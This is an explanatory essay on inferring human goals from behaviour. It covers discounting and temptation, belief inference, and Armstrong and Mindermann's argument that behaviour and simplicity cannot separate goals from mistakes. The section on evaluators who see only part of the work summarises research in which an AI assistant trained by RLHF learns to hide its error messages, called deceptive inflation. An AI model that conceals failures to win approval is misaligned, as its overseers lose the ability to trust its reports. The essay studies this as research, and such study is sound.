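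Preferring the fruit on this person's behalf also assumes that the low weight they give later health is a mistake. Someone who has thought about it and really does care a quarter as much about later health is choosing well when they take the snack, yet they make the same choices each evening as someone who gives it that weight by mistake.

Some kinds of short-sightedness are visible in a person's choices. Under exponential discounting, the kind that γ describes, delaying two rewards equally never changes which one the person prefers. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When day 30 arrives, this person changes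 their mind and takes the $100.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* puts such a reversal into a small decision problem. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, the benefit one step later is worth 30, and going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile from the start:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Every kind of discounting except exponential can produce reversals like this.

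Whether somebody buys the membership depends on whether they foresee the reversal. Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner. A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh things as they do now, so they buy the membership and don't use it. A sophisticated planner knows that the delay will start again from zero at each step and predicts their own choices correctly, so they realise that the money would be wasted and go straight home.

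An unused membership doesn't prove that a person discounts hyperbolically. Suppose the person enjoys buying the membership (reward 1), dislikes exercising (reward −1) and gets no benefit afterwards. With these rewards, both an exponential discounter and a naive hyperbolic one would buy the membership and go home. So even an observer who knows that the person is a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 can't tell these rewards from the original ones. Without discounting, the best plan under the original rewards is to exercise, for a total of 13, while the best plan under the alternative rewards is to buy the membership and go home.

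If a person discounts exponentially and the observer knows whether they choose optimally or Boltzmann-rationally, every reward function that fits their behaviour has the same optimal policy in that environment. The paper on non-exponential discounting proves that this fails for other discount functions, where inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough of the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. The result covers hyperbolic discounting, which extensive behavioural research favours as a description of people, and bounded planning, in which a person gives full weight to everything up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores the rest.

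### Inferring temptation from a few lunches

Evans and colleagues built an algorithm that infers preferences, beliefs and discounting together. In their example, simulated people walk around a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the café. Alice's walk makes little sense for a well-informed, consistent planner, because a second branch of the donut shop is closer to where she starts. A naive planner who wanted the café and gave in to temptation would walk this way, and a sophisticated planner would take Beth's detour.

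The algorithm assigns a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs, type of planner, discount rate and noise, starting from uniform priors within fixed limits. For Alice, the likely combinations are those in which either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donuts.

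How much more Alice must value the café than the donuts to take this walk depends on her discount rate, k. Suppose the donut shop is 3 steps from the start and the café is 2 steps beyond it. With k = 1, Alice's walk implies that the café is worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the donuts. With k = 0.5, the range is 1.4 to 2. A stronger preference for the café can therefore make up for a larger k, just as a larger gap in reward made up for a smaller β.

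Beth's walk is ambiguous in another way if her route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. Her walk suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she thought the shop was open, but it contains no information about noodles if she knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people rated explanations of the two walks. They knew the walker was well informed, and they had seen earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated yielding to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding it highest for Beth's. In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background. They mostly mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking one donut branch better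 than the other, and mentioned temptation less often. The algorithm produced the same three leading explanations for each walk.

In the third experiment, a walker chose donuts twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of the 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a reported margin of 7 points, so an even split is also plausible.

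The experiments show that an algorithm can reproduce the range of explanations that people come up with, but they can't show that the explanations are right, because the walkers were invented and success was measured by agreement with other people. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely.

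### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

Conversely, an observer who knows the reward function can learn something about a person's beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers treated winning the game as the reward and inferred what the players believed about serving in each direction.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first had people perform tasks whose goals the researchers knew. An algorithm looked for beliefs about the environment's dynamics that would make these people's actions nearly optimal. It then held those beliefs fixed while inferring what the same people wanted in new tasks.

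Even when the goal is known, a single task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs. If somebody is trying to reach one square on a grid, their button presses might make sense because they believe that every button leads straight to that square. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, since the same beliefs must then explain attempts to reach different squares. They also tried limiting the beliefs to outcomes that some button actually produces, which treats the person as confused only about which button does what.

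Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in a 7 × 7 grid whose buttons were scrambled, so that "left" might move them down. The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the people understood the buttons, failed to learn what they wanted, but it succeeded once it used the inferred beliefs. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first. They say that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

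Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and their play would have been closer to optimal in a slower version of the game. The researchers used the inferred slower dynamics to work out where each player was trying to go, then chose the thrusters that would take the craft there under the game's actual dynamics. Players succeeded significantly more often with this help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

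This is good evidence that the inferred dynamics are useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed in them. A player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly might also act as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but lack the mental resources to plan with them. The distinction hardly matters for steering the craft, but it would matter to somebody deciding whether to explain the physics to the players or slow the game down.

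### Evaluators who see only part of the work

People who judge a robot's behaviour can also have false beliefs about the robot. Gong and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that methods for learning rewards from people usually assume they have correct beliefs about how the robot works. If their beliefs are biased, the estimate of what they want can be wrong.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this for RLHF when the evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. Let G be the return, the total discounted reward of a history. An evaluator who sees an observation o has to average G over the histories that could have produced it, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Lang and colleagues write this average as (B·G)(o), where B is the table of the evaluator's beliefs. The evaluator then chooses between two observations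 by the Boltzmann formula, with this average in place of the reward.

When evaluators see everything and follow the Boltzmann model, their comparisons determine G up to an added constant, which is enough to find the best policy. When they see only part of what happens, their comparisons contain information about B·G, and standard RLHF treats B·G as G.

One example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation has a return of −2 if the error is visible and −3 if it is hidden, while leaving the system untouched has a return of 0. The log is empty both when the error is hidden and when the system is untouched. If the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that an empty log means an untouched system, they value an empty log at 0.1 × −3 = −0.3. They therefore prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 85% of the time, and training on their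 preferences teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such training goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, the system makes evaluators overestimate its results more than they would under the best policy. In overjustification, the system performs worse to avoid being underestimated, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if the state fully determines the observations, any trained policy that is worse than the best one has at least one of these faults. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly what policy the system was following and how the world works, a case Lang and colleagues call unrealistic.

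Correcting for a known B helps only in some cases, because the comparisons still determine G only up to a constant and a set of changes that Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. In the software example, raising the return of an untouched system by 1 and lowering that of a hidden failure by 9 leaves the value of the empty log at −0.3. An observer who knows the 90% figure still can't tell whether a hidden failure is worth −3 or −12. This ambiguity disappears if other comparisons fix the value of an untouched system. In other cases the ambiguity is large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret. Lang and colleagues' proof-of-concept experiments show that modelling what evaluators can't see can improve the trained policy.

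Their analysis of this correction assumes the observer knows B. If the observer doesn't, the same problem arises as with the dog. Even if the value of an untouched system is fixed at 0, a value of −0.3 for the empty log is consistent with both a 10% chance of a hidden failure worth −3 and a 30% chance of one worth −1. A visible failure is worth −2, so hiding it is worse than leaving it visible under the first belief and better under the second.

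## Why any reward function can fit any behaviour

In the examples so far, the observer was unsure about one part of the human model, such as the person's noise, beliefs or patience, and knew the rest. If the observer assumes nothing about the human model, behaviour alone gives no information about the reward function.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this difficulty informally in 2015. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that even this version was far from solved.

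For the person in the kitchen, the table would cover every evening in every possible kitchen. It would show exactly how often they would take the fruit if somebody moved it to the front, but not whether they would be better off. Researchers usually prefer the more accurate of two models, but Christiano pointed out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a system has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so he called the model of the mistakes "the main affair". He thought simple models of error were good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

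### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann made this argument precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model the human as a planner, which is any function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The planner contains everything about how the person decides, including their biases and errors. A decomposition of a policy π is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

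They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and consider policies that pick one definite action in each state. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a state can include everything that has happened so far. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a human model p with p(R) = π.
- For every human model p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

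The constant human model p, defined by p(R) = π for every reward function R, proves the first part. The second part only restates what it means for p to be able to produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it also works for random policies. In the kitchen example, the constant human model describes somebody who takes the snack on 80% of evenings whatever they want, so this person could want anything.

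Requiring a good fit to the observed behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. It rules out a model of how the person decides only if that model wouldn't produce the behaviour under any reward function.

### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann build three decompositions that fit any policy in their setting and contain no useful information about goals. Suppose a cupboard can be empty or hold biscuits or fruit. A person goes shopping when it is empty, eats the biscuits when it holds biscuits, and leaves fruit alone. The last three columns of the table give the reward function for each decomposition.

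| Cupboard | Action | Does the person do it? | Indifferent model | Greedy model | Anti-greedy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | go shopping | yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| empty | stay at home | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| biscuits | eat them | yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| biscuits | leave them | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fruit | eat it | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fruit | leave it | yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The indifferent model is the constant one from the proof, so a reward of zero everywhere fits as well as any other. The greedy model always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. It reproduces the person's behaviour in every state when paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person did. The anti-greedy model picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it reproduces the same behaviour when paired with the negative of that reward function.

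The three pairs imply very different ways to help this person. Under the indifferent pair, nothing the helper does matters. Under the greedy pair, the person already gets the highest possible reward at every step, so the helper should keep things as they are. Under the anti-greedy pair, the person gets a reward of −1 at every step, so the helper should get them to stay at home when the cupboard is empty, leave the biscuits and eat the fruit.

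The greedy pair also shows that any such policy fits a person who never makes mistakes. The observed action earns the maximum reward in every state, so someone who planned perfectly for the long term would act the same way. Under this interpretation, even the person's habits and slips count as things they wanted.

### Reversing the goals

An observer might reject these three pairs on sight. But Armstrong and Mindermann also show how to start from the pair that the observer finds most sensible and turn it into one with the opposite goals. For any human model p, define a reversed model −p by

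−p(R) = p(−R).

A person with the reversed model acts as someone with the original model would if all the rewards had the opposite sign. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The person with β = −1 in the snack example was a case of this. Acting against one's own interests over a longer plan takes some skill. If p describes someone who plans carefully but occasionally makes mistakes, −p describes someone who plans just as carefully against their own interests and occasionally serves them by mistake.

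Opposite reward functions can both explain the same behaviour sensibly. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player has a full house and must decide whether to call or fold. Only one unlikely hand can beat hers, but her opponent has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation. She plans sensibly under both explanations because they give her different beliefs about who has the better hand as well as opposite goals.

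### Why more observation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly. The observer can then predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer gives no new information.

A complete policy includes what the person would do after being manipulated, but it doesn't identify the manipulation. Suppose somebody starts buying a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. They may now want the product and be buying it rationally, or their wants may be unchanged and the advertisement may have stopped them from acting on those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine learning system could show people such advertisements and then naively conclude from the sales that those people like the product.

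Observing a person in new environments can remove some ambiguity about the reward function. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who sets the dynamics can distinguish reward functions that fit equally well in a single environment. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that if the dynamics of the observed environments differ enough, what an observer learns about the reward function carries over to new environments, even if the observer can't fully identify it. But these methods assume a model of how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann treat ambiguity from a person's unknown irrationality as a separate kind, which may remain even after observing the person in many tasks.

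In the earlier biscuit example, a person who saw the trip as a chore would mostly stay at home once the shop delivered. The reversed person, (−p, −R), enjoys the trip and dislikes biscuits, but acts like somebody with the opposite tastes, so they stay at home too. The equation −p(−R) = p(R) holds for any dynamics, so the two pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment.

A second environment can rule out some of the degenerate pairs. Suppose the person in the table stops going shopping once the shop delivers, and the observer assumes that the reward function hasn't changed. The greedy model uses only immediate rewards, so it can't explain why the same person in front of the same empty cupboard now stays at home. The anti-greedy model fails for the same reason. The indifferent model still fits, because it can return a different policy for each environment without using the reward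 function.

In the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann note that people would in practice settle the question by watching the player in other situations, such as when she knows her opponent's cards. Knowing she had the better hand, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted her opponent to win. But this test assumes that she acts on her goals when she is well informed, and a player with the reversed human model who wanted her opponent to win would also call.

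### What a prior has to supply

A Bayesian observer starts with a probability for each reward function and updates it according to how likely that reward function makes the observed policy. With an unknown human model, this likelihood is

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all human models p. In this setting P(π|R,p) is 1 if p(R) = π and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of a reward function is therefore the total prior probability of the human models that turn it into the observed policy. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, it is undefined without P(p). They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

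If all human models are treated as equally likely, the likelihood is well defined but is the same for every reward function. With three states and two actions in each, as in the table, there are 2³ = 8 possible policies. Suppose the observer has a finite list of reward functions, and each human model assigns one policy to each reward function. If every such model is equally likely, exactly one eighth of them assign the observed policy to any given reward function. P(π|R) is therefore 1/8 for every R, so the observed behaviour doesn't change the probabilities of the reward functions.

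An observer with an uneven prior can learn something. Suppose the only candidate reward functions are R and −R, which are equally likely at first, and the only human models are p, with a probability of 99%, and −p, with a probability of 1%. If the observer sees the policy p(R), the probability of R rises to 99% and stays there however many more evenings the observer watches. That confidence comes entirely from the observer's prior view that people rarely act against their own interests.

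A comment in *reward learning summary*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes a prior that would favour competent people. It scores each human model by the average reward the model earns on randomly drawn reward functions, and makes models with higher scores more probable. If R and −R are equally likely, the score of −p is minus the score of p, and the indifferent model scores zero. A competent planner p is then more probable than both −p and the indifferent model.

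But a perfect planner has the highest score. It fits every policy that picks one action in each state when it is paired with a reward function that rewards whatever the person did. To avoid concluding that people never make mistakes, the observer also needs a prior that makes such reward functions improbable. The comment uses a prior that favours simple reward functions, but whether simplicity is enough is a separate question.

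### How much a helper can lose

Because of this ambiguity, a helper may not follow the best policy for the person's true reward function. Regret measures how much value is lost as a result. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). That paper describes a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower, giving the maximum reading. If the robot knows nothing about how readings can go wrong, it can't tell whether the false reading is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the faulty sensor with an unknown human model, and the sensor reading with the person's policy.

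Whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which that policy has at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function. The proof pairs each reward function with its negative.

Let R be the reward function with the largest gap in value between the best and worst policies. Under R, let M be the value of the best policy, m the value of the worst, and v the value of the helper's policy. If R is the true reward function, the helper's regret is M − v. If −R is the true one, every value changes sign, so the best possible value is −m, the helper's policy has value −v, and the regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. That is half the largest possible regret, because R was chosen to make M − m as large as possible.

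Suppose a helper stocks the person's kitchen with either snacks or fruit. One is worth 1 to the person and the other is worth −1, but the helper doesn't know which is which. If the helper commits to one of the two possible reward functions and buys only snacks, the regret is either 0 or 2. If the helper tosses a coin to decide, the expected regret is 1 in either case, which is the lowest the helper can guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann's description of the potential regret as near-maximal fits the regret of 2 from choosing wrongly better than it fits the half in the bound.

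The bound covers every reward function with values in the allowed range, including strange ones. The reward function under which a given policy does badly could be that of a person who wants to go hungry. The bound doesn't average over reward functions or weight them by probability, so it doesn't show that a helper is likely to do badly or that acting on a best guess is unwise. The bound also doesn't depend on the person's behaviour. Theorem 1 connects the two by showing that behaviour alone rules out none of these reward functions.

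A 2018 NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound and that extending it to preferences took little work. The reviewer recommended emphasising the bound less than the paper's argument about simplicity.

### When the observer allows only some human models

One objection is that nobody allows every function as a human model. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about their own result, which they call unsurprising because a sensor that can fail in any way has no connection to the true reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training AI systems on learned rewards, says the reward function is identifiable if the person is fully rational and the system can choose the person's tasks. Researchers can relax some assumptions about rationality, but the problem is impossible to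 solve in full generality.

The proof of Theorem 1 as stated fails if the observer requires behaviour to depend on what the person wants, because this requirement excludes the constant human model. If the observer fixes a single human model, the only remaining ambiguity is the kind Cao and colleagues described, such as potential shaping.

Excluding the sign reversal requires another assumption, for example that people achieve their own goals better than they would by acting at random. Few observers would object to this, but it doesn't exclude a person who gets only some of their choices backwards. If β = 1, the person who takes the train on 95% of mornings and the snack on 80% of evenings has preferences of strength 2.94 and 1.39. The same behaviour would result if they had β = 1 for the commute but β = −1 in the kitchen, where they actually preferred the fruit by 1.39.

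Compared with tossing a coin, this second person gains 0.45 × 2.94 = 1.32 a day on the commute and loses 0.30 × 1.39 = 0.42 in the kitchen. The net gain is 0.90, so they satisfy the assumption. They are also plausible, because they resemble the person who reaches into the nearer drawer out of habit. To exclude them, the observer would have to assume that the person chooses well in the kitchen specifically, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

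The result therefore supports a narrower claim than "any reward function is possible". Whatever human models the observer allows, behaviour can't distinguish between two pairs of model and reward function that produce the same policy. How much this matters depends on which models are allowed. If only a positive, constant β is unknown, the pairs that fit one person differ mainly in the scale of the reward. If beliefs are unknown too, the detour around the dog can be worth taking under one pair and not under another. Behaviour can show that the set of models is too small, when no pair fits, but it can't give a reason to prefer one fitting pair over another.

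Inferring a person's goals from behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is an assumption about which goals are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that can't be learned from observation. People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person is going wrong. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions.

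Researchers who use restricted models still face some ambiguity. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people choose routes and activities, warns that two methods can produce the same policy even though the reward and the unobserved constraints mean different things in each. If a model leaves out something that affects people's choices, the learned reward can include the effects of their beliefs or constraints. For example, a driver who doesn't know about a shortcut can look like one who dislikes it.

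Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, conclude that researchers must either assume a human model or learn one from data in which the rewards are known. Reddy and colleagues learned one from such data. Known rewards can rule out models that behaviour alone can't. For example, if the observer knows that somebody is trying to reach a particular square, and the person keeps walking towards it, the reversed model no longer fits because the observer can't also reverse the goal. To use the learned model in other tasks, researchers must also assume that people decide in the same way there.

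## Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When many theories fit the same measurements, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule, Occam's razor, might also pick one pair of human model and reward function from all those that fit a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't pick the right one. They prove part of their argument and leave the rest as a conjecture, which other researchers dispute.

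### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) illustrates the idea with a picture of 900 black and white dots in ten rows. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, saying that each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones is shorter. If printing errors have changed a few dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is still shorter. With enough errors, the list gets so long that describing the bars saves nothing.

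"No free lunch" theorems show, roughly, that no method of learning or searching beats any other on average over all possible problems. Suppose a person has alternated between snack and fruit for 1,000 evenings. If every possible sequence of choices is equally likely, the record gives no reason to expect the pattern to continue tomorrow. The usual answer to these theorems is to prefer short descriptions.

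A simplicity prior gives each n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose "alternate forever" takes 20 bits and "alternate for 1,000 evenings, then always take the snack" takes 35. Both programs fit the record, but the shorter one is 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as probable, so the observer can expect the alternation to continue.

Favouring simpler explanations also looks promising for inferring goals. When all human models were equally likely, observing the policy didn't change the probability of any reward function. A simplicity prior makes some pairs of human model and reward function much more probable than others, so the observer can at least reach a conclusion.

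### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove

The proof starts from six basic operations. A program can apply a human model to a reward function to get a policy. From a policy, it can construct the matching indifferent model or the reward function for the greedy pair. It can pair a human model with a reward of zero, or a reward function with the greedy model. It can also reverse the sign of both parts of a pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that each operation takes only a few lines in any reasonable programming language. The greedy model, for example, needs only a loop that finds the available action with the highest reward.

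Combining these operations gives four recipes, which turn any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour into another pair that fits it.

| Recipe | Resulting pair |
|---|---|
| Compute the policy p(R), write a human model that always returns it, and attach a reward of zero | indifferent |
| Compute the policy p(R), write a reward function that gives 1 for following it, and attach the greedy model | greedy |
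| Build the greedy pair and reverse both parts | anti-greedy |
| Reverse both parts of (p, R) | (−p, −R) |

Write K(p, R) for the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if no recipe F ever adds more than c bits:

K(F(p, R)) − K(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R).

In such a language, the three degenerate pairs each take at most c bits more than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour (Proposition 7). Suppose, for example, that the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 100. Applying the first recipe to it gives the indifferent pair, which therefore takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The indifferent pair also fits the behaviour, so it can't take fewer than 1,000,000. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

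By Proposition 8, any pair (p, R) differs in length from (−p, −R) by at most c bits. This is because reversing the signs of either pair gives the other and adds at most c bits.

Both proofs are valid for any c, but the results mean little unless c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to expect a small c in ordinary languages, though they rely on intuition for what counts as small.

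Even a small c allows large differences in probability. With c = 100, one pair could be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as probable as another. If reversing the signs added 10 bits, the original pair would be 1,024 times as probable as the reversed one. The propositions therefore don't show that a simplicity prior gives the degenerate pairs much weight, because that depends on how complex the sensible pair is compared with them.

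### What they conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They conjecture (Conjecture 9) that the complexity of such a pair isn't close to the minimum. If describing it takes, say, 10,000 more bits than describing the degenerate pairs, the simplicity prior gives it negligible probability. They don't prove the conjecture, and they point out that a formal definition of a reasonable pair would probably already solve the problem of finding one.

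They believe the conjecture mainly because a reasonable pair must contain so much detail. They cite an experiment on anchoring, the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable human model has to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

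The human model and reward function together determine the bias function, which is how much value the person loses through mistakes in every state. This function is trivial for each degenerate pair, because the loss is the same at every step, but for a reasonable pair it is a vast collection of different numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging other people's mistakes to social skills, which feel easy but are very hard to program.

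They also argue that the behaviour doesn't determine these details, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what was rational. They cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Judgements also differ within a culture. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which answers were rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with standard decision theory. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of survey questions can also change what people say they value. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about whoever judged it reasonable, as well as about the person observed.

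The number of bits this adds depends on how the disagreements combine. Picking one pair from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. But if each of 1,000 possible biases needs a separate yes-or-no judgement, picking a pair takes 1,000 bits. The studies show that judgements differ, but not how many independent judgements a full model of a human would need.

Armstrong and Mindermann's last piece of evidence is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating goals from mistakes. They describe this as indicative, not as proof. Economists' best-known method, revealed preference, treats choices as if they were rational. Armstrong and Mindermann accept it as an approximation but note that somebody who fails to achieve an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

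### Kokotajlo's objection

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in an online discussion with Armstrong that Occam's razor might be enough to separate a person's goals from a model of how they decide. His "Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis" is that the reasonable pair of goals and decision model is the simplest way to generate the person's policy.

Suppose the shortest code that produces the person's choices works out what somebody with their goals and biases would do. Every degenerate pair would then contain the reasonable pair. The indifferent pair, for example, would consist of that code plus an instruction to ignore the reward function. A search for the shortest program would therefore find the reasonable pair first. Propositions 7 and 8 would still be true, because the degenerate pairs would be only slightly longer than the reasonable pair, which would have the minimum length.

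Kokotajlo thinks the evidence for Conjecture 9 overlooks the possibility that the reasonable pair is the simplest way to generate the human policy. The pair is complex, but so is the policy, because a large and messy brain produces it. The evidence would need to show that something simpler than the pair generates the same policy. The pair also contains information that the policy lacks, but this doesn't matter, because the same is true of any way of generating the policy. For example, "twenty nines" is a shorter description of a number than its written digits, even though it contains the spelling of "twenty", which the digits don't.

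He also objects that the same argument would work equally well against using Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. A degenerate theory could start from an empty universe and have a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Another could put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Since these theories can use the shortest description of the history, they are only slightly more complex than the simplest theory. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists have long searched for a complete theory without finding one, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

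### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong answered that physicists are mainly trying to predict events, which corresponds to predicting a person's policy. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could complete that task, but someone observing a person would still have to separate the person's goals from their mistakes.

Kokotajlo replied that physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, which requires them to separate laws from initial conditions. He argued that if the only law is that a fixed list of events happens, then posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

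Another participant pointed out that physicists have an advantage because the laws of physics apply at every moment, so the history of the universe shows them applied to a huge number of different states. An observer of one person sees the model of how that person decides applied to only one reward function. There is therefore no obvious reason for a short description of the person to separate the decision model from the reward function.

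The bias function is central to Armstrong's case for the conjecture. Since a reasonable pair determines both the policy π and the bias function b, it can't be much simpler than the two together:

K(p, R) ≥ K(π, b) − a small constant.

So either there is a simple way to get the bias function from the policy, or the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the policy. Armstrong compares this to two compressed files, one that unpacks into a picture and another that unpacks into the same picture plus an unrelated one. The file with two pictures must be larger.

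Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the answer. If the shortest program for the policy already contains the human model and the reward function, the bias function adds almost nothing to the length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but said it needed support, and that the failure to find a simple method so far was evidence against it. This evidence is fairly weak, because under Kokotajlo's hypothesis the method would start from the shortest program for a complete human policy, which nobody has ever had.

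A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper had questioned the same step. The submitted version derived a formal result by assuming that describing the policy and the bias function together takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, where C is a constant that limits the complexity of the simple operations. The reviewer called this a strong assumption without justification, thought the 5 looked chosen to make the proof work, and asked for an upper limit on C. If C is large, a huge number of pairs may be as simple as the degenerate ones, so the result means little. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of the assumption convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

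One participant argued that the reasonable pair is unlikely to be exactly the simplest, because if N pairs are about equally simple, its chance is about 1 in N, or close to zero when N is large. Kokotajlo answered that many of these pairs are just a simpler pair with a modification added, so a search for the simplest would not select them. The 1 in N figure also depends on treating the reasonable pair as a random draw, whereas Kokotajlo hypothesises that it resembles what actually produces the behaviour.

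Armstrong wasn't very worried about the three degenerate pairs themselves, because two bits of information would rule them out. But he expected slightly less degenerate pairs to take their place, and thought that anyone who excluded all of those too would end up specifying the reasonable pair by hand.

The simplest explanation seems right in some cases and wrong in others. Kokotajlo imagines somebody who gives little to charity, and does so conspicuously and ineffectively. This person may care about the poor but have several biases that explain the pattern of giving, or may only want to look caring. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would also find it more convincing. The online post *Goal-directedness* describes a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. On reasonable measures of accuracy and complexity, the explanation that the wasp wanted to end up in the trap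 scores better than the explanation that it wanted sugar. A strong preference for simple explanations can therefore lead an observer to interpret a mistake as a goal.

Kokotajlo's objection shows that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't established that Occam's razor fails. But it gives little reason to think the razor succeeds, and Kokotajlo himself suspects it doesn't. He expects that better theories of the brain will describe many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which to respect and which to correct.

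### Programming languages and running time

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that somebody could design a language in which the program for the reasonable pair is the single character "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. The lengths of the shortest programs for the same pair in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

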